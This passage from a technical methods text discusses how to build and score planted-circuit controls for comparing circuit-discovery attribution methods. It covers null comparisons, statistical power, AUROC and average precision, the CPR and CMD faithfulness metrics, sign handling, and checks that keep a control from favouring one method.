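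The designer can make random edge sets fairer by matching each circuit edge with an outside edge whose value changes by a similar amount between the clean and corrupt inputs. But this also removes part of the real difference between the circuit and other edges, since circuit edges often matter because they carry information that changes. Both nulls should therefore be reported. The unmatched set tests whether the circuit matters more than typical edges, and the matched set tests whether the network is especially sensitive to what the circuit carries. A comparison that includes EAP should not also match on gradient size, because that would remove much of the information that EAP uses but exact patching does not.

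### Requiring enough power

A control needs enough statistical power to detect the effect it contains. Eftekharizadeh first tested attribution on a strong effect, the influence of a cue on the model's answer. The 24 highest-scoring of 476 components recovered 91% of that effect, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same types in the same layers. This showed that the procedure could find a large effect.

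For the much weaker effect on the explanation, Eftekharizadeh set two requirements for interpreting any ranking. The effect had to be at least twice its spread, and the top components had to recover at least twice as much of it as matched random ones. Neither requirement was met, with ratios of 0.57 and 1.85. On a different subset of prompts, the second ratio had been 2.42, which would have looked like a success on its own. Without the requirement on spread, a low second ratio could mean that the effect involves many components or that the measurement is too noisy to rank them.

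A comparison of attribution methods needs a similar requirement, but it should not depend on any method's scores. The designer can switch the inserted signal on and off and measure the change in output. If the change averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1 across inputs, the average is only one standard error from zero with 25 inputs and two with 100. If this measurement does not clearly detect the signal, the result for that dose is undetermined, and a method that misses the signal has not failed the test.

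The designer should set the number of inputs in advance and report any shortfall. To reach 90% power for Qwen3-8B, Eftekharizadeh needed 429 prompts on which the model resisted the cue, but found only 389, which gave 86% power. Eftekharizadeh kept the model in the study and reported the lower figure.

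## Scoring a recovered circuit without rewarding one method

When testing methods on a planted circuit, the designer knows which edges belong to the circuit. The designer can compare each method's edge scores with that list, or measure how well the network performs when it keeps only the high-scoring edges. Only the second test is possible on ordinary models, so most published rankings depend on it. The two tests can rank methods in opposite orders. Smaller choices can also reverse the order, such as whether to count a component that works against the behaviour as important.

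### Precision, recall and AUROC

Precision is the share of reported edges that belong to the planted circuit, and recall is the share of the circuit's edges that the method reports. Both depend on the score threshold for reporting an edge. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, so comparing methods at one threshold each partly measures how well someone chose the thresholds.

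AUROC uses the whole ranking instead. With $P$ members, $N$ non-members and a score $s$ for each edge,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{PN}\sum_{i \in \text{members}}\ \sum_{j \notin \text{members}} \Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. It also equals the area under a curve that plots recall against the share of non-members reported as the threshold falls.

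AUROC can be misleading when few of a network's edges are members of the circuit, as is true for most circuits. Suppose a network has 10,000 edges and 20 are members. A gradient method ranks 100 non-members first, then all 20 members, then everything else. A mask-learning method keeps 15 of the members and gives every other edge a score of zero.

| Score | Gradient method | Mask-learning method |
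|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Members among the top 20 edges | 0 | 15 |
| Average precision | 0.09 | 0.75 |

Average precision is the precision at each member's rank, averaged over all members. The gradient method has the higher AUROC because its 100 false positives are 1% of the non-members. The mask-learning method scores lower because the five members it missed tie with 9,980 non-members at zero. A researcher who planned to study the top 20 edges would get no members from the gradient method.

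A designer should therefore also report average precision or the precision among the top $P$ edges. At that size, precision equals recall and nobody has to choose a threshold. However, average precision depends on the share of edges that are members, so it cannot be compared between networks where that share differs.

Methods that give only a yes or no for each edge produce ties, and their AUROC depends on how the evaluator handles them. Suppose one run of ACDC returns 15 of the 20 members and no other edges, which gives a single point on the curve. If the evaluator assumes that ACDC would rank the remaining edges at random and draws a straight line from that point to the end of the curve, the AUROC is 0.88. If the evaluator gives no credit beyond the point, the AUROC is 0.75. Under this stricter rule, running ACDC at more thresholds usually raises its score, so its rank depends partly on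 how much computing is spent on it. The same rule should apply to every method that produces ties, and the designer should fix the number of thresholds in advance.

### Two areas under the faithfulness curve

For ordinary models, Mueller and colleagues summarise faithfulness over many circuit sizes. Let $m$ be the logit difference between the answer to the clean input and the answer to the corrupt one. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $\mathcal{N}$ is

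$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the result when everything outside the circuit takes its corrupt value, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result when every component does. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

If $C_k$ is the circuit made of the top fraction $k$ of the edges, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

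$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. When both come from the same circuits, they are closely related:

$$\text{CMD} = 1 - \text{CPR} + 2\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\ f(C_k) - 1\big)\,dk$$

If no circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, the integral on the right is zero and the two scores contain the same information. Otherwise, the overshoot raises CPR but makes CMD worse.

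Mueller and colleagues estimate the areas by evaluating circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joining the results with straight lines. Because the size axis is linear, circuits with at least 20% of the edges carry 85% of the weight, while those with 1% or less carry 1.4%. For comparison, the published indirect-object circuit contains 3.2% of GPT-2 small's edges. A ranking that recovered nothing until every edge was included would still have a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75, because of the line joining the results at the last two sizes. Random rankings for the indirect-object task get the same values.

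Neither area has a known best value for a particular model. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG's CPR is 3.20, so its circuits averaged more than three times the full model's logit difference.

### One set of scores, two orders

A small network shows how these scores can disagree. It has ten components. Three of them, $a$, $b$ and $c$, determine its output, $c + a - b$, and the other seven are inert. Every component has the value 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupt one, so the full network outputs 1 and the fully ablated network outputs 0. A circuit's faithfulness therefore equals its output.

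Because the computation is additive, exact patching, EAP and EAP-IG all give $c$ and $a$ a score of 1, $b$ a score of −1 and the inert components 0. The evaluator still has to decide whether to rank by signed or absolute score. If ties among the three active components are broken in the order $c$, $a$, $b$, the circuits have these faithfulness values:

| Number of components kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 9 | 10 |
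|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed order: $c$, $a$, seven inert, $b$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Absolute order: $c$, $a$, $b$, seven inert | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The plain average over the ten sizes can stand in for the areas:

| Score | Signed order | Absolute order |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, with $a$, $b$ and $c$ as members | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Mean faithfulness (like CPR) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Mean distance from 1 (like CMD) | 0.8 | 0.1 |

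The signed order puts $b$ below all seven inert components, so members outrank non-members in only 14 of 21 pairs. Leaving out $b$ keeps the output at 2 for most circuit sizes, which raises mean faithfulness. An evaluator who used CPR would choose the signed order, and one who used AUROC or CMD would choose the absolute order, although both orders come from the same attribution scores.

The result also depends on how the evaluator breaks ties. With absolute scores, putting $b$ first lowers mean faithfulness from 1.1 to 0.7 and raises mean distance from 0.1 to 0.3, while the AUROC stays at 1.00. Averaging over random tie orders removes this dependence.

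A designer who only wants to know what promotes the output might instead list just $c$ and $a$. The signed order would then have an AUROC of 1.00, and the absolute order would have 0.94 because $b$ ties with both members. CPR therefore agrees with the labels only when they leave out opposing components.

### Whether the sign should count

This choice matters for GIM, the gradient method that leads on CPR but only matches EAP-IG on CMD. Edin and colleagues point out that CMD uses absolute scores, whereas CPR keeps the sign. GIM's lead on CPR could therefore come from better distinguishing positive contributions from negative ones, which CMD does not measure. This is a reasonable objection to relying on CMD alone. In the ten-component network, a method that mistakenly gave $b$ a score of +1 would have the same absolute order and the same CMD.

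Mueller and colleagues use two scores because they distinguish two goals. CPR is for finding the components that support a behaviour, while CMD is for explaining the model's whole algorithm, including the parts that work against the right answer. They note that earlier studies often mixed these goals, for example by searching for components with an effect in either direction and then scoring the circuit on performance.

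The designer of a planted circuit chooses the goal when writing the labels. If the labels include opposing components, CPR is the wrong summary. The designer also knows the direction of each member's effect, so they can measure sign accuracy directly, as the share of members to which a method gives the right sign, instead of inferring it from CPR. Methods that score edges by the change in KL divergence from the original output should be exempt from this sign test, because that score measures how far the output moves but not in which direction.

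Sign handling can matter more than the choice of method. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by signed and by absolute scores on five tasks in three models. EAP averaged 0.53 with signed scores and 0.43 with absolute ones on their summary of faithfulness. It averaged 0.56 and 0.39 on their summary of how much performance drops when the circuit is corrupted. The default version of their own method, JuntaLearner, beat signed exact patching by only 0.01 on the second measure and tied with it on faithfulness. If they had reported only the absolute baselines, JuntaLearner's advantage would have looked much larger.

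### Rankings on planted and ordinary networks

Mueller and colleagues give the AUROC of ten methods on their planted indirect-object network and the CMD of the same methods on ordinary models. The table shows the same task in three networks:

| Method | AUROC, planted network | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP with mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
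| EAP with learned replacement values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Mask learning | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP with corrupt values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blending input embeddings | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

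(Information flow routes is a method without interventions, which links two nodes if one's output vector resembles the other's input vector.)

The rank correlation between the methods' AUROC and CMD rankings is about 0 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for Qwen. Exact patching causes much of this difference, because it is the best method on GPT-2 small and the worst on the planted network. Without it, the correlation for GPT-2 small rises to about 0.35. These figures are rough because they come from only ten methods and one planted network, but they give little reason to expect one ranking to predict the other.

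A faithfulness score can favour a method that uses the same replacement values as the evaluation. On the planted network, the three versions of EAP score within 0.05 of one another. On GPT-2 small, the version with corrupt values has a CMD of 0.03, and the other two are near 0.30. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference because their evaluation also replaces everything outside the circuit with corrupt values.

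The difference in rankings is hard to explain from this table because both the score and the network change. A designer can separate the two explanations by also computing CMD on the planted network. If the AUROC and CMD rankings still disagreed there, the scores would be responsible. If they agreed, the planted network would be the more likely cause.

### The 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the same benchmark, scored on private test data. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The two most successful approaches improved different stages of the process.

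Hybrid-Ens averages the edge scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and edge pruning that starts from EAP-IG's scores. The entry by Nikankin and colleagues instead changes how a circuit is selected after scoring. It recomputes EAP-IG on resampled data and discards edges whose sign is unstable. It reserves a fixed share of the circuit for the most positive edges and fills the rest by absolute score. It assembles the circuit with an optimisation program rather than a greedy search.

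Both entries have results for three combinations of model and task:

| Task and model | CPR, Hybrid-Ens | CPR, Nikankin | CMD, Hybrid-Ens | CMD, Nikankin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.88 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Hybrid-Ens has the better CPR in all three comparisons but the worse CMD in two of them, by only 0.01 each time. The two metrics disagree much more on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, where Nikankin and colleagues' entry has a better CPR than EAP (1.22 versus 1.00) but a worse CMD (0.45 versus 0.09).

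A team can adjust the share of positive edges in the selection rule to suit either score. A better benchmark result may therefore come from better selection rather than better attribution. A control for comparing attribution methods should apply the same selection rule to all of them and test selection rules separately, with the attribution scores held fixed.

Arad and colleagues report no AUROC on the planted network for any of the submitted methods. The competition therefore shows progress in finding circuits that preserve behaviour, but not whether the new methods are better at recovering a known circuit.

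### JuntaLearner and Matryoshka Attribution

The two areas can be far apart, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed in 2026 when they compared Matryoshka Attribution with JuntaLearner on 12 combinations of model and task from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Matryoshka Attribution learns a ranking of components by patching everything outside the circuit, the same operation used to measure faithfulness, while JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself.

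Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. On $1 - \text{CMD}$, summed over the 12 combinations, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 (an average CMD of 0.24) and Matryoshka Attribution scored 1.0 (an average CMD of 0.92). Random edge rankings on the benchmark have a CMD of about 0.7, so a method that leads on CPR can look worse than chance on CMD. This comparison is only approximate, because the random circuits consist of edges and the two methods' circuits consist of nodes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran JuntaLearner only once on this benchmark, without tuning, and used the circuits released by Matryoshka Attribution's developers.

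They also propose a third summary, the circuit recognition score (CRS), because both areas give so little weight to small circuits. For a curve $h$ measured at circuit sizes $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_J$,

$$\text{CRS}(h) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \min\{1, h(\ell_j)\}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where the weight $w_j$ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale. At the benchmark's ten sizes, circuits with 1% of the components or fewer get nearly 40% of the weight, compared with 1.4% under CPR and CMD. Values above 1 count as 1, so overshoot brings neither credit nor a penalty.

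Vaidyanathan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two faithfulness curves for a subject-verb agreement task. The first shows recovery of the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward, while the second stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the components, then overshoots. The second curve scores slightly higher on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and $1 - \text{CMD}$ (0.95 against 0.94), but lower on CRS (0.59 against 0.76).

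However, CRS does not settle the question of sign. In the ten-component network, every circuit in both orders has faithfulness of at least 1, so both orders get a perfect CRS even though one ranks a member last. On the benchmark, Matryoshka Attribution has the higher CRS for faithfulness because its curve rises earlier, so the method that scores best on faithfulness changes again.

Each method also does best on the measure closest to its training objective. On Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own 15 combinations of model and task, Matryoshka Attribution scored higher on faithfulness in eight. JuntaLearner's default version scored higher in 12 on "kill", the drop in performance when the circuit is patched. Kill is one minus what Arora and colleagues call completeness, apart from the choice of replacement values. JuntaLearner also scored higher in 13 on "net", which subtracts the average damage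 that patching the circuit does to the model's other tasks. Neither method trains on net directly, and net can reveal when a circuit is made of general-purpose heads.

### Edge-level and source-level scoring

Behavioural scores also depend on which connections remain intact while the circuit runs. The edge-level evaluation of Bayat Makou and colleagues keeps only the selected edges. Their source-level evaluation also keeps the other outgoing edges of the same nodes, which made circuits in their copying task look much more accurate.

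Suppose a method selects one outgoing edge from each of ten nodes, each of which has 200 outgoing edges. Source-level evaluation runs all 2,000 edges. If the evaluator still reports the circuit's size as ten edges, the circuit looks tiny and accurate.

Mueller and colleagues avoid the mismatch by counting an included node as all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only some of a node's neurons, each of these edges counts in proportion:

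$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

Here $N_u$ and $N_C$ are the sets of neurons in node $u$ and in the circuit. The rule makes sizes comparable, but it puts methods that select whole nodes at a disadvantage. On GPT-2 small, node attribution patching has a CMD of 0.38, compared with 0.03 for EAP, and Mueller and colleagues think this is probably because each node accounts for so many edges. The disadvantage is fair if the goal is a small set of edges. If the labels are nodes, the evaluator should convert edge scores to node scores by a rule fixed in advance, and count nodes.

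Edge-level evaluation is stricter, so a designer should check that it can still detect real differences between circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task where a cue determines whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules depended on different groups of components. Circuit discovery then found circuits that differed in both structure and function. For stable results, the researchers suggest repeating discovery and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs.

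### When faithfulness favours the worse of two circuits

The disagreements so far have come from how evaluators summarise faithfulness. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues asked a more basic question, which was whether a circuit can score higher on faithfulness than another of the same size while reproducing the model's behaviour less well.

Each circuit received two scores. Faithfulness $F$ was the negative KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, measured on 100 validation prompts. Held-out agreement $Q$ was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, with everything outside the circuit resampled. For the greater-than task, $Q$ was instead how often the predicted year was later than the starting year. A pair of circuits is misranked if one has the higher $Q$ and the other has the higher $F$.

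The candidates in the first experiment were copies of a reference circuit with some components swapped for components outside it, so no discovery method could have caused the ranking errors. Under resampling, ranking by faithfulness put 4.4% to 7.8% of candidate pairs in the wrong order on four tasks in pretrained models, and 0.7% to 16.3% on ten of Gupta and colleagues' planted networks. Measuring $F$ with zero ablation instead raised the rate for the greater-than task from 4.4% to 53.4%.

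They then compared circuits found by four methods. They ran each method with 30 random seeds on each task, made every circuit the same size as the reference, and compared only circuits from the same method. Under resampling, the results were:

| Method | Misranked pairs, pretrained models | Average loss in $Q$ | Misranked pairs, planted networks | Average loss in $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 7.2% | 0.32 points |
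| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 2.5% | 0.11 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 8.4% | 0.34 points |
| Subnetwork probing, edge masks | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 16.2% | 0.12 points |

Changing the metric did not help. Across all four methods on the pretrained models, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Replacing signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, and two circuits can respond differently to this change. To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed in $Q$ by at least 0.5 points. For each pair, they tried up to 50 sets of excluded connections, restoring the original signals on each set and checking whether $F$ then favoured the circuit with the higher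 $Q$. A set counted only if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They found such a set for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

These results show that faithfulness and answer agreement often disagree, but the disagreement may be less damaging than it looks because most of the gaps are small. The misranking rates include any gap larger than rounding error, and with 100 test prompts, a single prompt can cause a loss of one percentage point. In the first experiment, only 333 of the 2,879 misrankings on pretrained models under resampling involved a loss of at least five points.

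Ties also affect the misranking rates. In seven of the ten planted networks, EAP-IG's circuits averaged 100.00% agreement, so nearly all pairs of those circuits tied on $Q$. Geng and colleagues include ties in the total but do not count them as misrankings. EAP-IG's rate of 2.5% is therefore low partly because there was rarely a worse circuit to choose.

$F$ and $Q$ also measure different things. Suppose the full model always gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.9. Circuit X gives it 0.6 on every prompt. Circuit Y matches the model exactly on 95% of prompts and gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on the rest. X picks the same answer as the model on every prompt and Y does so on only 95%, so X has the higher $Q$. But the average KL divergence is 0.23 for X and 0.03 for Y. This pair counts as misranked with a loss of five points, although many researchers would say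 Y is closer to the model.

More seriously, $Q$ is measured under resampling. If resampling distorts the context in which a circuit runs, it distorts both $Q$ and $F$, so $Q$ can't serve as an undistorted standard. When $F$ comes from zero ablation, the misranking rate partly measures how differently zero ablation and resampling rank circuits. Such a difference is expected, because even correct labels depend strongly on the ablation.

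The restoration test can also succeed by chance. If each set of connections had a 10% chance of reversing a ranking, at least one of 50 independent attempts would reverse it 99.5% of the time. Applying the same search to correctly ranked pairs would be a useful comparison. If it reversed nearly all of those as well, the 96 reversals would show that rankings are fragile, but not that restoring the context corrects them.

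The most important limit of $Q$ for designing planted controls is that it does not measure how well a method recovers the planted circuit. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism, and their data contain a clear example. In nine of the ten planted networks, EAP-IG's circuits had a higher average $Q$ than the planted circuit at the same size, and in the tenth both scored 100%.

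Their swapped candidates can be used to test faithfulness against labels instead. A circuit with 5% of its members swapped for outside edges has 95% precision and recall, and one with half swapped has 50%. A designer can count how often faithfulness is higher for the circuit with more swaps, without using $Q$. For this test, the swaps should be made in the list of labelled edges rather than in the larger set that Geng and colleagues keep when running the circuit.

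## Checking a control for bias before using it

Even with correct labels and a fair score, the designer's choice of which planted circuits to include can by itself determine which method wins. Designers can detect most biases of this kind by running checks before they compare any methods, and reviewers can ask for these checks afterwards.

### How the choice of circuits picks the winner

For the five small computations scored by hand earlier, a method counts as finding a component if it gives that component a score of at least 0.5.

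| Computation | Noising | Denoising | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| AND | Found | Missed | Found | Found |
| OR | Missed | Found | Missed | Found |
| Saturation | Found | Found | Missed | Found |
| Sharp threshold | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |

Three designers could each pick a reasonable-looking suite from these and reach different conclusions:

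| Suite | Noising | Denoising | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, AND | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Additive, OR, saturation | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Additive, AND, sharp threshold | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Denoising and the gradient each tie for first in one suite and come last in another, though all three designers would report correct numbers. A table that lists results separately for each computation lets a reader work out the ranking for any mixture of them, which a single average does not.

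The choice of cut-off also affects the ranking. Integrated gradients score exactly 0.5 on AND and OR, so a cut-off of 0.6 would move them from joint first to joint last in the suite of additive and AND circuits. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) points out that arbitrary cut-offs strongly affect conclusions in medical image segmentation, and that this problem has received little attention in attribution. Designers should therefore publish the raw scores with the number of finds.

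### The steps and how well established they are

| Step | Bias it can reveal | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the estimand | Labels that answer a different question from the one a method answers | Established in statistics, recent in interpretability |
| Derive labels without any tested method | Labels that repeat one method's output | Established |
| Compute exact effects by brute force | A mismatch of estimand that looks like poor approximation | Established on small models |
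| Measure gradients, redundancy and signs inside and outside the circuit | Circuits that suit one family of methods | Mostly inferred |
| Pair each computation with its mirror image | An advantage for noising or denoising | Inferred |
| Give every method equal tuning and compute | Extra effort that looks like quality | Established in part |
| Keep some constructions unseen | Settings fitted to the control | Established for prompts, inferred for constructions |
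| Repeat over prompts, seeds and networks | Luck | Recommended but uncommon |
| Report by construction before averaging | Weights hidden in an average | Established for tasks, inferred for planted computations |

A step is "established" if researchers already take it in published work, and "inferred" if the evidence supports it but its value as a check is untested. Neither Gupta and colleagues' comparison nor Mueller and colleagues' follows the whole procedure.

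### Writing down the estimand

A written estimand names the inputs, the intervention and the output metric. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a general form for scores between 0 and 1:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,]$$

Here the input $X$ and the intervention $I$ are drawn from declared distributions $\mathcal{D}$ and $\Pi$, and $Y$ is the score. Changing $\Pi$ changes the claim. Asiaee compressed one layer of a small image classifier from 512 units to 256, then swapped activations between images in both versions. The two versions agreed 98.4% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

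The designer should then work out what each method would return if it computed its own estimand perfectly, and compare that with the labels. For mask learning, Chen and colleagues proved that the smallest fully faithful circuit contains every edge into an AND or additive gate but only one edge into each OR gate. A control with three two-input OR gates therefore has eight smallest circuits, each of which omits three of the six OR edges. If the labels require all six, even perfect mask learning loses points. The designer may still want those labels, but should say that the test rewards finding redundant edges.

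Some methods do not fit a given estimand. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) ranks attention heads and MLP weight matrices without using a corrupt input. It computes the gradients of the loss for many prompts and their paraphrases, extracts the directions that these gradients share, and credits the components that contribute most to those directions. Labels that depend on what a corrupt input changes may not suit such a method. A designer could restrict its scoring to components whose label is the same under every intervention.

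### Deriving labels without a tested method

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) explains that one attribution method should not supply the ground truth for another, because the comparison measures how similar the two methods are. Its example is a common test that deletes words and measures the change in output. If the test deletes one word at a time, it is identical to the attribution method leave-one-out. Similarly, scoring a method against labels from patching one edge at a time measures how similar the method is to single-edge patching.

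Published circuits are a less obvious case. *IBCircuit* (2026) takes its labels from earlier studies, as Conmy and colleagues did. Its method beat the others on the indirect-object task but lost to ACDC on the greater-than task, which the paper suggests may be harder to learn because it has many acceptable answers. Differences in how the earlier researchers found the two circuits could also explain the result, and these labels cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

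Training can set a circuit's location without using any attribution method. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) does this by adding adapters to a pretrained model. Adapters are small trainable additions whose internal units are called latents. Examples of the chosen behaviour update only a reserved group of latents in each adapter, while all other examples update every latent. The designer then ablates the reserved group on held-out prompts to check that the behaviour depends on it.

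This method labels a region rather than a circuit. Some reserved latents may do nothing for the behaviour, or may suppress it, so the paper measures a form of precision, the proportion of a verified circuit that lies inside the group. Recall remains unknown. If ablating the group destroys the behaviour, the group is necessary, but latents outside it could be necessary too. Ablating random groups of outside latents would help test this.

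### Computing exact effects by brute force

In a small network, the designer can patch every edge on every prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, count two runs of the network for each edge and prompt. At that rate, 100 prompts take 3,000 runs in a compiled network with 15 edges and about 6.5 million in GPT-2 small.

These exact effects should not serve as the labels, but they help explain a method's errors. Suppose that exact noising has an AUROC of 0.80 against labels from the design, and EAP has 0.70. Exact noising falls 0.20 short of a perfect score because its estimand differs from what the labels represent, and a better approximation of noising would not close that gap. EAP loses a further 0.10 through approximation. An approximation can also score higher than the exact effects. For example, EAP-IG can give both inputs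 of an OR gate a score of 0.5 where exact noising gives zero. But if exact patching does worse than chance, as it did on Mueller and colleagues' planted network, the designer should find out why before ranking any methods.

Patching edges in pairs measures redundancy. Let $e(a)$ be the drop in output when edge $a$ takes its corrupt value, and $e(a,b)$ the drop when both edges do. The interaction is

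$$e(a,b) - e(a) - e(b)$$

which is 0 for the additive circuit, −1 for AND and +1 for OR. A network with 15 edges has 105 pairs, so the designer can measure them all. GPT-2 small has about 528 million, so the designer would have to sample. An average can hide both kinds of gate because their interactions cancel, so the designer should report how many pairs are positive and how many are negative.

If a control has only 15 edges, the designer can test all 32,768 subsets of them. This gives the exact Shapley values and every smallest faithful circuit, so the designer can check the ideal answers of several methods directly.

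### Comparing the circuit with the rest of the network

The designer should measure gradient size, interactions and the sign of each effect inside and outside the circuit. The AUROC of each property by itself summarises how well it separates circuit edges from other edges. If ranking edges by gradient size gives an AUROC of 0.95, gradient methods may score well even if they estimate effects inaccurately. Some separation is natural, because edges that affect the output often have larger gradients. But if gradient size separates the two groups much better than the exact effects do, the control probably favours gradient methods.

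The designer should also count the members with negative effects before choosing between signed and absolute scores, because a signed ranking puts them last.

For networks too large for brute force, Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score for each component:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|}$$

The score's numerator measures the curvature that attribution patching leaves out, and its denominator contains the attribution patching estimate. A value near 1 means the omitted part is about as large as the estimate, so the score can flag doubtful estimates in a large model. However, the score is undefined when the estimate is zero, as it is for both the OR gate and the saturating function at the clean input, so it cannot show that a planted control is free of the worst cases.

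### Pairing each computation with its mirror image

Exchanging the clean and corrupt inputs turns AND into OR, and the same exchange is possible for any computation. Suppose the original output is $f(a,b)$. After the exchange, write $a' = 1-a$ and $b' = 1-b$, and measure the behaviour as $g(a',b') = k - f(1-a',\,1-b')$ for some constant $k$. The noising score of $a'$ is then

$$g(1,1) - g(0,1) = f(1,0) - f(0,0)$$

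which is the denoising score of $a$ in the original. If a suite contains every computation together with its mirror image, noising and denoising must therefore have the same total.

The additive circuit is unchanged when reversed, so adding reversed versions of saturation and the sharp threshold to the original five computations completes the pairs, for a suite of seven. Noising and denoising each find six of the seven, integrated gradients find five, and the gradient finds three. The gradient's three include reversed saturation, although it overstates that effect fourfold.

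Pairing does not balance the other comparisons. With another threshold and its mirror image added, noising scores eight of nine and integrated gradients scores five of nine. The tie between noising and denoising also doesn't show that noising misses OR and denoising misses AND, so the designer still needs the full table.

For many tasks, pairing only requires running each prompt pair in both directions. Pairing is harder when the corrupt prompt has no right answer. For example, if the corrupt version of an indirect-object sentence contains three unrelated names, the designer needs a new prompt pair or a new metric for the reverse direction.

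### Equal tuning and compute

Every method should get the same inputs as well as the same network. Geng and colleagues set a good example by using separate prompts for finding circuits, measuring faithfulness, testing behaviour and calculating mean activations. For resampling, they took each test prompt's replacement activations from three other prompts and used the same three for every circuit, so differences between circuits could not come from some getting luckier replacements than others.

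*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) identifies two common sources of unfairness in tests of input attribution: how researchers process the scores, and which model output they explain. The equivalent choices in circuit attribution include whether to take the absolute values of scores and whether to use the logit difference or KL divergence. The designer should treat every method the same way unless a method's definition requires otherwise, and should report any exceptions.

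Equal tuning is harder to define. Mask learning needs a learning rate, a sparsity penalty and a number of training steps, while EAP has fewer settings. If each method gets 20 trials, EAP's settings are searched more thoroughly. Plotting each method's score against the number of trials would show whether more tuning could change the ranking.

EAP and its variants still need tuning. Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits that seven combinations of method, averaging rule and replacement value found in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in either. On the greater-than task, one combination's circuit had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit.

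Comparing methods at equal compute requires counting all the compute each one uses. In their tests of Guided-AP, Zhang and colleagues included the exact measurements used for calibration and the time spent fitting the corrections. They project that a correction learned from earlier prompts saves as much compute as it took to learn within a few thousand prompts, while learning which components to check can take tens of thousands of prompts to reach that point. A control with 100 prompts would therefore undervalue these versions if it counted all the compute used for learning, and overvalue them if it ignored calibration.

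### Keeping some constructions unseen

Private test prompts, such as those in the 2025 shared task, prevent developers from fitting a method to particular sentences, but not to a particular planted circuit. A developer who knows that a control contains only additive and AND gates can choose noising without seeing the test prompts.

A designer can avoid this by writing a program that generates constructions at random, with different gates, layers, threshold positions and degrees of redundancy. Developers tune their methods on a published sample. The designer then freezes the methods' settings and tests the methods on new, unpublished constructions, including some with types of computation missing from the sample. After the comparison, the designer should publish these constructions so that others can check them for mistakes, and generate new ones for the next comparison.

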